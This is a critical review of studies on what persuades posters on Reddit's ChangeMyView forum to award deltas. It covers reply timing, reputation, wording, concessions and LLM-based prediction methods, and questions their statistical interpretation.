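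None of the experiments on pairs gave the writers a public audience like CMV's, which might admire a concession or treat it as a defeat. People who read spoken conversations got a harsher impression than people who heard them, which suggests that CMV's readers also get a harsher impression than listeners would. To find out whether an audience makes a writer less willing to yield, researchers would have to keep the discussion in text and vary only who can read it.

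## When do people in online debates say that they have changed their minds?

In the experiments on speech and writing, each person talked with one partner or a small group. A CMV poster may hear from dozens of challengers in an evening and can choose which to answer. Because several people often try to change the same person's mind about the same thing, Tan and colleagues could compare the successful attempts with the unsuccessful ones. They collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 and looked for patterns in the first 18,363 threads, which contain about 1.1 million posts and replies by nearly 70,000 people. They then tested their predictions on 2,263 later threads. They do not claim that any of the patterns causes persuasion.

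How common deltas seem depends on which threads one includes and whether one counts posts, debates or comments. Tan and colleagues mostly studied active threads, in which challengers wrote at least ten replies and the poster wrote at least one. About 30% of these ended with a delta from the poster. Manzoor (2020), in *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*, counted 91,730 posts up to October 2019, active or not, and found that 23.5% of posters had conceded. Those posts led to about a million debates, each made up of all the exchanges between one challenger and the poster, and challengers won 3.5% of them. Per comment, the rate is about 1%. The preprint of *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* gives 57% of posts, but for a selected set of threads that averaged 93 comments each. Any one challenger will therefore probably fail, but a poster who attracts many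 challengers has a fair chance of conceding to one of them.

### Early replies

In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early challengers still did better when Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only first-time CMV commenters, which suggests that the pattern isn't only due to regular users seeing new posts sooner and arguing better.

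Classical research on message order doesn't predict this, because it mostly concerned messages on opposite sides. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people the two sides of a court case. The first side had the advantage when people received both together and gave their opinion a week later. The second side had the advantage when people received it a week after the first and gave their opinion immediately. Miller and Campbell attributed both results to forgetting. On CMV, nearly all the challengers argue against the poster, who can reread any of their comments.

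A simpler explanation is that posters pay more attention to early replies. The rules require posters to be available in the first three hours, so they are probably reading when the first replies arrive. Reddit also uses votes to decide which replies to display first, and an early reply has more time to collect them. Tan and colleagues mention the effect of votes but think that arrival time still matters when a poster is following the thread closely. By the time late challengers reply, someone may also have already made the best objection and received the delta for it.

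One of Tan and colleagues' results is weak evidence that attention matters most. They later compared pairs of replies in threads where they had reason to think the poster had seen several counterarguments. Predictions based only on order of arrival were right 54.3% of the time in these threads, barely better than chance. But they had also matched the pairs for wording, so this result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. A forum could settle the question by showing each poster the replies in random order.

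### Long exchanges

Tan and colleagues also looked at exchanges between the poster and a single challenger. The challenger's chance of earning a delta at first rose with the number of replies they wrote, then fell. Among challengers who wrote five replies, about one in 3,000 earned a delta, and none of the 129 who wrote more did.

The rise and fall resembles a classical finding on repetition. In 1979 Cacioppo and Petty played people the same message one, three or five times, and agreement first increased and then decreased. They thought repetition at first helps people take in the arguments, but later bores them and makes them object. Challengers, however, usually vary what they say instead of repeating the same message. The rise and fall fits DeGroot's averaging model less well, because in that model a poster who keeps listening keeps moving closer to the challenger's view.

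The success rate can also fall with each reply even if later replies are no less persuasive. Suppose that a challenger could persuade 10 posters in 100, and that each reply wins over half of the persuadable posters who remain. The first reply succeeds with 5 posters in 100. By the fifth, most of the persuadable posters have given a delta and left, so those who remain are mainly people the challenger could never have persuaded, and the success rate is about 0.3%.

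The real fall was steeper than that. Oddly, roughly 3,000 exchanges reached five replies, but only 129 went further. Reddit hides deeply nested comments behind a link, which may discourage people from continuing and could also make late deltas harder to collect. The sharp drop after that point may therefore be partly due to the website's design.

### More challengers

Posters were more likely to give a delta when more people challenged them, but each additional challenger added less. More challengers bring a wider choice of arguments, and their number may also put pressure on the poster. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues compared branches of a thread that had the same number of replies, between two and four. People within a branch tend to discuss the same argument. Branches with a single challenger produced more deltas than branches with several, so extra people behind one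 argument did not seem to help. The comparison is imperfect because a weak opening reply may attract more people, possibly including some who disagree with it.

Probability alone can explain the diminishing returns from additional challengers, without any psychological effect. If every challenger had an independent 3.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 30% with ten challengers, 51% with twenty and 76% with forty. The second ten add 21 percentage points, and the next twenty add only 25. The low success rate of late arrivals would reduce the gains further.

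### Two replies to the same post

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each challenger who had won a delta with the unsuccessful challenger in the same thread whose opening reply used the most similar words. They measured similarity by leaving out common words such as "the" and dividing the number of distinct words that the two replies shared by the number that appeared in either. The two replies about speed limits described earlier are one such pair. This gave them 3,456 pairs for finding patterns and 807 later pairs for testing predictions. Each prediction had to pick the winner from a pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

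Winning replies tended to be longer. Picking the longer reply in each pair identified the winner about 60% of the time for opening replies, and 66% when the researchers included everything the challenger wrote in the exchange. A longer reply can contain more reasons, but as Petty and colleagues pointed out, length can also act as a persuasive cue in itself. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after cutting the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

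After replies were cut to equal length, the winning ones still contained more links and a larger share of definite articles ("the" rather than "a"), which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that being specific helps. Their words were also calmer, as rated on a scale where "librarian" is calm and "terrorism" is not. Before the cut, winning replies also contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case", but that difference disappeared when the lengths were equal.

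The best predictor of which reply won was its word overlap with the original post. If a reply uses 80 different content words (words that carry the subject matter) and 20 of them also appear in the post, the overlap is 25%. Winning replies overlapped with the post less than losing replies did in content words, but more in function words like "the" and "of". Predictions based on overlap alone were correct for 65.1% of the later pairs, compared with 59.6% for a standard method based on which words a reply contains. They were almost as accurate for the shortened replies, where length was no help in predicting the winner.

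In the matched sample from *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, words shared with the post made up a smaller part of the winners' vocabulary than of the losers' (24.5% against 28.5%). The paper mistakenly reports this as a finding that similar language persuades. The mistake is easy to make because winners shared more different words with the post (about 50, against about 44 for losers), but a longer reply will share more words in total.

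New content words may be a sign that the challenger raised a point the poster hadn't considered. Somebody following Bayes' rule should respond to a new point, since one they had already taken into account is no reason to change their mind. But word overlap doesn't measure how far apart two opinions are, because a reply can share most of its words with the post and still contradict it. The finding therefore neither supports nor contradicts social judgment theory's claim about distance.

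### Which posters are open to persuasion?

Tan and colleagues tried to predict from the opening post alone whether the poster would give a delta. They used 10,743 posts that had each attracted at least ten challengers, so that posters wouldn't seem stubborn just because few people had tried to persuade them. People shown two posts and asked which writer was persuadable did no better than chance. Their program, given a persuadable poster and a resistant one picked at random, would rate the persuadable one higher 54% of the time (an AUC of 0.54).

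Tan and colleagues found a few weak but plausible signs of whether a poster would change their mind. Posters who wrote "I" and "me" gave deltas, which mark a changed view, more often, and those who wrote "we" and "us" gave them less often. Posts by people who did not change their minds were more excited in tone and used more words such as "certain", "nothing" and "wrong". Tan and colleagues connect the use of "I" and "me" with experiments in which people became more open to evidence after affirming their own worth. It could equally be that people write "we" when they are defending a group.

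The score of 0.54 gives little support to the view that strong commitment narrows what a person will accept. Commitment may not show in how people write, or CMV may attract too few strongly committed people to provide a contrast. Whether someone changes their mind may also depend a good deal on who replies, which nobody can tell from the opening post.

### Does a good reputation persuade?

CMV shows next to each challenger's username how many deltas they have earned. This may signal credibility to readers, as Oppenheimer's name did on an article in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. People with more deltas change others' minds more often, but they might just argue better. Tan and colleagues found that frequent challengers had a higher success rate from the start and did not improve over time. Manzoor also found no sign of improvement in his larger dataset.

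Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Influence via Ethos*, tried to isolate the effect of reputation itself. They compared challengers who had answered the same post, adjusting for each challenger's past success rate and the text of the reply. These adjustments miss some differences between challengers, so they chose the challenger's average position in past queues of replies as a source of reputation unrelated to ability.

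If two challengers are equally able but one has usually replied second and the other twelfth, the first will have collected more deltas, because early replies succeed more often. If the first now also wins more debates from the same place in the queue, the extra deltas are the likely reason. Economists call a source of variation like past place in the queue an instrument. It works only if it affects present success through reputation alone. That condition could fail if, for example, people who usually reply early have more free time and stay longer to answer the poster's objections.

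By this method, ten additional deltas raised the chance of success by 31% of the forum's average, or about 1.1 percentage points if that average is 3.5%. In Manzoor's earlier presentation of the work, reputation accounted for 89% of the combined effect of reputation and skill when the challenger's reply was long and 82% when it was short. Reputation's share was 83% when the opening post was long and 90% when it was short. The ELM and Chaiken's theory would predict this pattern if long replies are tiring to evaluate and long opening posts come from people who care about the subject.

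In *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) tested the effect of reputation with a randomised experiment on the forum. With the moderators' agreement, they hid the delta counts of about half of the 19,965 challengers who had at least one delta, for ten weeks from December 2020. A program removed the counts every minute because the forum's software restored them whenever someone earned a new delta. The table shows how hiding the count changed a challenger's average success rate.

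| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Effect of hiding the count (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | −0.1 |
| 10–39 | 844 | +1.2 |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 |

When posters couldn't see challengers' delta counts, there was no detectable change in success rate for challengers as a whole or for those with fewer than ten deltas. The success rate of the most successful challengers fell by about 41%, while that of the middle group rose by 84%. The middle group's gain would not be expected from the Yale experiments or *Influence via Ethos*. The researchers suggest that posters notice a score of 15 and think poorly of it. When posters could see the count, they also disputed more of what challengers with fewer than 40 deltas wrote.

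These results are weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers divided the challengers into three groups after seeing where the effect changed direction, which makes chance differences look more convincing. Chance alone would produce an effect as large as the top group's about 4% of the time. Challengers also compete on the same posts, so hiding one person's count may help another. Members of the middle group had an average success rate of only about 1.4% with a visible count, yet together they changed the poster's view on 5.8% of the posts they challenged. The average may therefore count members who challenged nobody as failures, in which case part of the gain could reflect who took part.

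The experiment also casts doubt on the size of the earlier estimate. If every ten deltas added 1.1 points to a challenger's chance of persuading someone, hiding the count of a challenger with 100 should lower that chance by about 11 points. For challengers with 100 or more, it fell by only 2.4. This may be because regular users recognise the best-known challengers without seeing the count, but it seems more likely that the 31% estimate doesn't apply to very high scores, or that it includes advantages other than the visible count.

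This gives some support to Hovland's view of credibility, at least for the few people with outstanding records. But a delta count is a poor measure of expertise, because much of it comes from persistence. During the experiment, the 72 challengers with 100 or more deltas challenged an average of 76 posts each and succeeded on 6.9% of them. Challengers with one to nine deltas averaged about one post each and succeeded on 5.8%. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) likewise found that people who took part in more threads were more likely to be among those who earned the most deltas.

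That study also found that commenters who won deltas had already tended to express values closer to the poster's, and did not depart from their usual values to win. This could mean that people are more easily persuaded by someone who shares their outlook, as social judgment theory would suggest. But commenters choose which posts to answer, and they may have better arguments on subjects where they understand what matters to the poster.

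### Position in the discussion

Successful challengers also differ from unsuccessful ones in how many replies they send and receive within a thread. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* treats each thread as a network in which a reply is a link from one person to another. It compares winning challengers, just before the delta, with unsuccessful ones who had used similar words. Winners had sent slightly more replies (2.14 against 2.02) and received slightly fewer (1.37 against 1.52). A program that used only language to identify winners had an AUC of 0.648. Adding the ratio of replies sent to replies received raised it to 0.701.

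The researchers suggest that successful challengers first explore other people's views and then combine them. But these challengers' higher ratio of replies sent to replies received may instead result from timing. Just before a delta, the winner has by definition posted something that the poster hasn't yet answered, which raises the ratio, while the poster may already have answered the loser.

The paper presents its results as support for the ELM, with network position as a peripheral cue. But Reddit doesn't display this ratio, and few posters would calculate it themselves. The classification of language also changed between versions. The 2023 preprint assigns it to the central route because it reflects the merits of an argument, while the version published in 2024 assigns it to the peripheral route. Both versions present the results as support for the theory, and the ELM's critics object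 to this kind of flexibility.

There is better evidence that success brings attention. After the delta, winners gained about 2.2 more replies than the matched losers, and the gap was almost as large without replies to the winning argument. On average, 64 replies preceded the first delta and 29 followed it, so there was still an audience. In Katz and Lazarsfeld's terms, a thread may produce its own opinion leader. However, winners may have received more replies because they were still in the thread after the losers had left.

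### What people do after a delta

If a delta marks a real change of mind, it might affect which communities people comment in afterwards. *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, 2023) followed about 29,000 people who had posted on CMV about social or political subjects, just under half of whom had given a delta. The study recorded which of 51 political and social Reddit communities each person commented in during the year before the post and the year after it. It counted people as having left a community if they commented there only before the post, and as having joined it if they commented there only after.

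Overall, people who had given a delta were no more likely to join or leave communities than people who had not. The two groups differed in seven of the 51 communities, most of which were devoted to political satire and memes. In six of the seven, people who had given a delta were more likely both to join and to leave, so they weren't moving in one political direction. But in The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, they were more likely just to leave, by about 20%. Petruzzellis and colleagues think people might have left without others joining because Reddit restricted the forum and eventually banned it. But a ban should drive out both groups equally, unless they posted at different times.

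Posting on CMV at all was more strongly associated with changing communities than giving a delta was. The odds that CMV posters would change communities were about 1.5 times as high as for similarly active users of AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. People probably post on CMV when they are already reconsidering their views or becoming more interested in politics. This selection would produce the difference even if nobody on CMV ever persuaded anyone.

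Petruzzellis and colleagues also trained a program to predict which communities people would join or leave after a delta. Its predictions were nearly as accurate using the text of the CMV post as using the person's whole history of participation. The researchers conclude that the topic of an opinion change is connected to later behaviour. But they trained the program only on people who had given deltas, so its accuracy may just reflect that people who write about a subject tend to move among communities about that subject.

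Deltas may be sincere despite the lack of an overall difference. Someone who concedes one point about taxation has little reason to stop reading an economics forum, and people whose politics have changed may stay to argue with old allies. Some posters in the comparison group, who gave no delta, will also have changed their minds later or without saying so. A more direct test would look at what the same people later wrote about the view they had posted.

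## Which messages change minds, and do psychological theories help to predict them?

Tan and colleagues compared winning and losing replies mainly by their wording. Counting links or shared words can help identify the winning reply, but it doesn't explain why that reply worked. Psychological theories concern qualities that are harder to count, such as whether a message seems true, holds attention or makes the reader feel understood. People used to have to judge these qualities one message at a time. LLMs can now judge thousands of replies cheaply, and several recent studies of CMV use them for this.

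### Rating forum replies with questions from the laboratory

Hoang and colleagues tried to predict deltas with questions that psychologists had asked about messages in experiments. The questions come from *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated as *Truth Wins*. Participants wrote messages either to persuade people of a claim or to attract attention online. The researchers told some writers to use true information, some false information and others whatever they liked. Ten people then rated each message on five-point scales and reported their belief in the claim before and after reading the message.

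Hoang and colleagues used these data in four steps:

1. They fitted a regression to the human ratings. This is a formula that predicts how much a message changes belief from its other ratings.
2. Three LLMs rated the CMV replies in Tan and colleagues' matched pairs. Each LLM received the original post and both replies, and scored each reply from one to five on eight features: how influential, interesting, interesting if true, positive, negative, shareable, truthful and attention-holding it was.
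3. The regression converted these scores into an estimate of how much each reply would change a reader's belief.
4. A program called a random forest used the eight scores and the estimate to label each reply as a winner or a loser.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on a reply's label. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply scores above three for attention and, if so, whether it scores below two for negativity. The program builds each tree from a different random sample of the replies and considers only some of the scores when choosing each question, so the trees make different mistakes. Hoang and colleagues used 300 trees.

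They fitted the forest to Tan and colleagues' earlier pairs and tested it on the later ones. The table compares the forest with two simpler methods: using the regression's estimate alone, and asking the LLM directly which reply was more persuasive. Guessing would be right half the time.

| LLM | Regression alone | LLM asked directly | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 54.3% | 64.9% | 73.2% |
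| Gemma2-9B | 63.8% | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.2% | 61.7% | 72.6% |

A model that only counted how often each word occurred was right 56.5% of the time. Letting the forest use combinations of two scores made almost no difference.

### What does an accuracy of 82% show?

The forest did better than the other methods with all three LLMs, but with scores from LLaMA3 and Mixtral it was only about three percentage points more accurate than Tan and colleagues' own program, which didn't use an LLM. *Changing Views* (Dutta, Das and Chakraborty, 2019) gives that program's accuracy as about 70%.

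The result with Gemma2 is much better, but odd. Gemma2 was the smallest of the three LLMs and the worst at choosing the persuasive reply when asked directly, yet its scores produced the most accurate forest. It may be better at scoring separate qualities than at weighing them together. But its scores may also have reflected the order of the replies. The prompt in Hoang and colleagues' appendix labels the replies "comment1" and "comment2" without revealing which one earned the delta, but they don't report whether they shuffled the order. If the winner always came first, any tendency to score the first reply slightly higher or lower would have let the forest identify winners regardless of what the replies said. Running the test again with the replies swapped would settle this.

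One of the eight features was also close to the question the researchers wanted to answer. Their paper calls it "influential", but the label in the prompt was "persuasive". With Mixtral's scores, this was the most useful feature.

Hoang and colleagues ranked the features by shuffling each one's scores among the replies and measuring how far accuracy fell. The most useful feature was "interesting if true" with LLaMA3's scores and "attention" with Gemma2's. They conclude that emotions connected with knowledge, such as curiosity and interest, help to change beliefs. That is plausible, but the LLMs agreed less about "interesting if true" than about simpler features such as positivity, and nobody compared their scores with human ratings of the same replies. We therefore don't know whether people found the same replies interesting as the LLMs did.

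Even a correct accuracy figure would not show how well the method works on the forum, because half the replies in the test had earned a delta. *An Inclusive, Real-World Investigation of Persuasion in Language and Verbal Behavior* (Ta, Boyd and colleagues, 2022) found that only 0.61% of direct replies to posts earned one from the poster. Suppose a forest labels 10,000 direct replies and is right 82% of the time, both for replies that earned a delta and for those that didn't. It would identify 50 of the 61 replies that earned one, but it would also wrongly select about 1,790 others, so fewer than 3% of the replies it selected would have earned a delta. Its real performance might be better, since many replies without a delta are probably easier to reject than those in the matched pairs.

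Hoang and colleagues call the regression their theory-driven model. Its accuracy of 54% to 64% shows that a formula fitted to one set of messages and human ratings predicts poorly when applied to LLM ratings of a different kind of message. This result does not show whether the ELM or social judgment theory is correct, because the model includes no information about the poster's motivation, the challenger's reputation or the distance between their opinions.

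### Does it matter whether a message seems true?

Truthfulness was among the least useful features with all three LLMs. But in experiments by Fay and colleagues, with 4,607 participants in total, perceived truth was the main driver of persuasion. Messages from writers told to use true information changed beliefs more than messages from writers told to use false information. According to *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026), the false messages often made people believe the claim less.

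The two results may be compatible. Participants who could use any information they liked wrote persuasive messages that readers found almost as truthful as those written under instructions to be accurate. If CMV's challengers behave in the same way, their replies will differ little in truthfulness, so truthfulness can't distinguish successful replies from unsuccessful ones, even if it helps to persuade. Hoang and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

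The ranking method can also make an important feature look unimportant. If the most truthful replies are usually also the most influential, shuffling the truthfulness scores barely worsens the forest's predictions, because it can use the influence scores instead. An LLM's judgement of what is true may also differ from the poster's.

Fay and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, so we can be confident that the instruction to use false information made messages less persuasive. It is less certain that readers were responding to whether the messages were true, because people may write less fluently when they have to invent facts, and readers whom a message has convinced will naturally rate it as true. In the same experiments, willingness to share a message depended mainly on positive emotion and social engagement. Hoang and colleagues nevertheless found that shareability helped predict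 deltas, which is another reason to doubt that the LLMs' scores measured the same qualities as the human ratings.

### Long, analytical replies

Ta and colleagues used simpler measures, which a program can calculate from the words alone. They analyzed 9,020 replies: all the direct replies that had earned a delta from the poster between January 2013 and October 2018, and a similar number of unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They measured features that earlier research had linked to persuasion and used a statistical procedure to select the most useful ones, which left five. The table shows how a one-unit increase in each (probably one standard deviation) changed the odds of a delta, with the other four held constant.

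| Feature | Odds of a delta multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 1.23 |
| Reading difficulty | 1.10 |
| Analytical rather than story-like language | 1.10 |
| References to oneself ("I", "me") | 0.92 |
| Variety of words | 0.54 |

Variety had the largest effect, and Ta and colleagues suggest that repeating key words helps readers follow a complicated argument. But they measured variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number, and this ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. A 50-word reply might contain 40 different words, a ratio of 0.8, while a 400-word reply might contain 200, a ratio of 0.5. They included length in the same analysis, but the ratio doesn't fall in a straight line as length rises, so some of the effect of length could still appear as an effect of variety.

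Emotional language went with fewer deltas, whether it was positive or negative. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that winners used calmer words.

Ta and colleagues use the ELM to explain their results. People who invite strangers to challenge them are probably willing and able to think, so they should follow the central route, and long, analytical replies give them more to think about. This explanation is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it, because it measured neither the posters' motivation nor how carefully they read. Length can also act as a cue, persuading people who don't read carefully. The ELM predicts that the same reply will affect readers differently, so a test would have to compare posters who differ in motivation or ability. Manzoor's comparison of the effects of reputation for long and short replies came closer to this test.

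### Stories

*ARGUS* reports that comments with more storytelling were more likely to earn a delta, which may seem surprising if analytical language persuades. Seven students read 620 CMV posts and comments and marked which contained a story. Some of them also rated features such as suspense and curiosity, which here means that a text leaves readers wondering about missing details of past events. The researchers trained language models on these labels and applied them to 963,253 comments. A comment one standard deviation higher on the story scale had 1.57 times the odds of earning a delta, after allowing for its length and differences between users. Curiosity had the strongest association, at 1.82 times the odds.

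In earlier work by some of the same researchers, Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2025) found no consistent link between stories and success on CMV, and reported that highly persuasive users told fewer stories. *ARGUS* attributes the difference partly to measuring stories on a scale rather than as present or absent. This can't be the whole explanation, because its own analysis with a yes-or-no measure also found a strong link, with odds 1.86 times as high.

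The choice of comparison may matter more. Ta and colleagues compared direct replies to the same posts, and all of these replies were attempts to change the poster's view. The analysis in *ARGUS* covers comments throughout the threads, including quarrels between challengers, brief jokes and, apparently, the posters' own remarks. Such comments seldom earn deltas and rarely tell a story. Almost any sign of a serious contribution would therefore seem persuasive by comparison, and controlling for length only partly removes the problem.

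The finding on surprise is also unstable. Surprise seemed to reduce the odds of a delta when the researchers measured it on a scale, but to increase them by about half when they recorded it as present or absent. *ARGUS* takes this to mean that a little surprise helps and a lot does not. Alternatively, the results may conflict because surprise, suspense and curiosity usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

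### Conceding, sympathising and attacking

Freeborn and colleagues studied the strategies challengers use in a reply rather than its style. Their data, a subset of Tan and colleagues' collection, contain 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments. An LLM labeled each reply's strategies with phrases of a word or two, producing more than 1,700 phrases. With the LLM's help, the researchers grouped these into ten categories, and the LLM then marked which categories each reply used. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each strategy changes the odds of a delta when the others stay the same. A positive coefficient means replies using the strategy were more likely to earn a delta.

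| Strategy | What it includes | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | Granting points, finding common ground | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | Acknowledging emotions, expressing gratitude | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility | Citing evidence, quoting sources | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | Emotional language, personal attacks | +0.02 | 0.805 |
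| Setting boundaries | Stating limits and exceptions | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Reframing and redefining | Redefining terms | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Providing alternative perspectives | Other explanations, counterexamples | −0.14 | 0.157 |
| Using logic and evidence | Analogies, data, statistics | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | Pointing out flaws, dismissing arguments | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
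| Deflecting | Changing the topic, dismissing views | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

The coefficients for conceding something (+0.86) and for a direct challenge (−0.37) are harder to interpret than those in an ordinary logistic regression, because the model also includes an LLM's forecast of whether the discussion would end in a delta and lets the effect of each strategy depend on that forecast. Without the forecast, the coefficients would mean that conceding something multiplied the odds of a delta by about 2.4 and that a direct challenge cut them by about 30%. With it, the coefficient for conceding might describe only discussions forecast to have no chance of a delta, or only those forecast to be certain of one. Freeborn and colleagues don't report the figures that would show how the effect varies between these extremes.

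The researchers themselves warn that people checked few of the LLM's labels, and that using LLMs both to forecast results and to label strategies could build the same biases into both.

The result for concessions also conflicts with earlier work. Musi and colleagues had human annotators identify concessions made as part of an argument, and found them almost equally common in winning and losing comments. Freeborn and colleagues' category is broader, since it includes offering a compromise and looking for common ground. Perhaps these help, while granting a point before arguing against it does not.

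Challengers may also make concessions after the poster has begun to soften. Once a poster writes that an objection is interesting, the challenger has good reason to be gracious in return. If the poster then awards a delta, the gracious reply will get the credit, even though the poster was already changing their mind.

### Asking for a smaller change

Concessions may also succeed because they reduce how much the poster has to give up. Suppose a poster argues that all zoos should close. One challenger defends zoos in general. Another concedes that most should close but makes an exception for those that breed endangered species. The poster can accept the second reply while keeping nearly all of the original view, and under CMV's rules should still award a delta. Liz Weeks gave a delta to a reply of this kind.

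Social judgment theory would predict this success, because the second reply is more likely to fall within the poster's latitude of acceptance. But a high success rate wouldn't show that such replies change beliefs more on average. If 6% of posters accepted the modest argument and became 10 points less confident in their view, the average change would be 0.6 points. If only 3% accepted the bolder argument but became 40 points less confident, the average change would be 1.2 points, even though the bolder argument received half as many deltas.

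Challengers also seem to persuade more often when they express values close to the poster's, though it is hard to tell what causes what. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* used an LLM to identify 19 values, such as achievement and concern for all people, in exchanges between a poster and one challenger. The gap between the values in the opening post and those in the challenger's first reply did not predict a delta, but the gap over the whole exchange did. When that gap was one standard deviation wider, the odds of a delta were about 32% lower. The researchers suggest that successful challengers come to emphasise what matters to the poster.

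The measure for the whole exchange also includes what the poster wrote later. Posters who change their minds may begin to mention the challenger's values, especially when explaining why they gave a delta, so the agreement could be a result of persuasion. The finding that winners' values in other threads were already closer to the poster's is better evidence, because the exchange can't have affected those values. But on this measure, a gap one standard deviation wider went with only about 8% lower odds of persuasion.

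In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Lukin, Anand and colleagues, 2017), people recruited online gave their opinions on subjects such as abortion, gun control and climate change. They then read either a balanced professional summary or a factual or emotional exchange from a debate forum, and gave their opinions again. People who started near either end of the scale changed by 0.43 points on average, and the rest by 0.51.

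This fits the old idea that strong opinions are harder to move, but the difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It may not reflect resistance to arguments, because people at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. A balanced summary also doesn't push readers towards either side, so the averages presumably measure the size of a change regardless of its direction. If so, they include accidental differences in where people put the slider.

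The balanced summaries changed opinions more than the factual or emotional forum exchanges, which did not differ overall in their effect. Lukin and colleagues found some signs that personality matters. For instance, emotional exchanges were more effective with conscientious people. If so, no single list of persuasive features will work for every reader.

### Does evidence help or hurt?

Freeborn and colleagues do not advise challengers who want a delta to leave out statistics, although their coefficient of −0.16 seems to imply that they should. They think concessions make people more receptive to evidence, while a direct challenge can strengthen the background beliefs on which the two people disagree.

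The evidence that logic and data make messages less persuasive is weak. When researchers test ten strategies at once, they have a good chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05 even if none has any effect. A common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.005, but the p-value for logic and evidence was 0.029. Citing evidence and quoting sources belong to a different category, credibility, whose coefficient was slightly positive and not statistically significant. The LLM's labels also don't distinguish good uses of statistics from bad ones.

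Other results modestly favour evidence. In Tan and colleagues' study, winning replies contained more links. Ta and colleagues found that messages were more persuasive when they used analytical language and less persuasive when the writers talked about themselves. In Fay and colleagues' experiments, the only ones here that randomly assigned the type of information, true information was more persuasive than false information.

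Evidence may also look harmful because of when people use it. Challengers have more reason to look up figures when a poster has rejected their first argument, or when they are asking the poster to give up a view entirely. These attempts will often fail, but they might have failed more often without the figures. Similarly, strong drugs can look dangerous because doctors give them to the sickest patients.

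These studies give little reason to think that evidence puts people off, and somewhat better reason to think that people are put off by dismissive replies and demands to abandon their view completely. To separate these effects, researchers could have people rate how large a change each reply asks for, then compare replies that ask for about the same amount. Better still, they could write one reply in four versions, with and without an opening concession and with and without data, and randomly assign each reader to one. None of the CMV studies has done this.

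### Predicting the outcome of a whole discussion

Choosing between two replies is easier than predicting whether a discussion will change the poster's mind. Freeborn and colleagues cut each discussion off at a random point and had two versions of the LLM Llama 3.1 rate the chance of a delta from 1 to 10. They converted the ratings to probabilities, with a rating of 1 becoming 0% and a rating of 10 becoming 100%, and evaluated them with the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a delta, 0 for none), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if a delta follows and 0.49 if it doesn't.

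The larger version scored 0.312 and the smaller one 0.282. After the researchers adjusted the forecasts with a small amount of data, the scores improved to 0.238 and 0.236. Forecasting the average rate of deltas for every discussion would still do slightly better, with a score of about 0.231.

The adjusted forecasts look much better on the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted deltas that occur with the share of real deltas that the program predicts. The larger version scored 0.776 out of 1. However, a reference score of 0.231 implies that either 64% or 36% of these discussions ended in a delta. If it was 64%, a program that predicted a delta every time would have an F1 score of 0.78. The LLM may have learned little more than that deltas were common in this sample. Freeborn and colleagues say that adding the ten strategies improved the forecasts, but they don't give scores for the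 improved versions.

In *Have You Been Convinced?*, Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) tried to predict deltas from the structure of the argument. Their neuro-symbolic system combines an LLM with fixed rules. The LLM divides a discussion into short statements, decides which ones support or attack others, and identifies the poster's central claim. Each statement has an initial strength, which the rules raise if it has strong support and lower if it is under strong attack. The rules are applied repeatedly until the strengths settle. If the strength of the central claim has changed by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system predicts a delta.

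In this system an attack counts three times as much as support. Suppose the central claim starts at 1 and the statements around it have settled at 0.5. With one statement on each side, the claim's strength falls almost to zero, and the system predicts a delta. With four supporting statements and one attack, the claim's strength ends at about 0.95, and the system predicts no delta. The researchers say the system often fails this way, because a large amount of support outweighs a good objection. A real poster might give four weak reasons and abandon them all after one reply.

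The formula also does not distinguish between the central claim becoming stronger and becoming weaker. A claim that starts at full strength can only become weaker, but in other versions of the system, a large increase in strength would also count as a change of mind.

Bhargava and colleagues tested the system on 384 discussions of health, migration, climate and European integration, of which 202 had ended in a delta. Its best AUC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The version with the best F1 score, 0.57, had an AUC of only 0.51. A simple regression using four counts, such as the number of direct attacks on the central claim, had an AUC of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.56. The researchers write that their system moderately outperformed this baseline, but its best AUC was lower. Two LLMs that read the discussions without training for the task scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Both were fairly small, so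 a more capable LLM might do better.

### Accurate predictions and good explanations

A psychological theory can be correct and still predict poorly. Kumkale and colleagues' data support an effect of source credibility, but if two readers see sources that differ in credibility, the one with the more credible source is more persuaded only about 60% of the time. That is about what one might expect from a theory that correctly identifies one influence among many. Most of the programs described here also have no information about what the poster already knew, how carefully they read or how confident they were.

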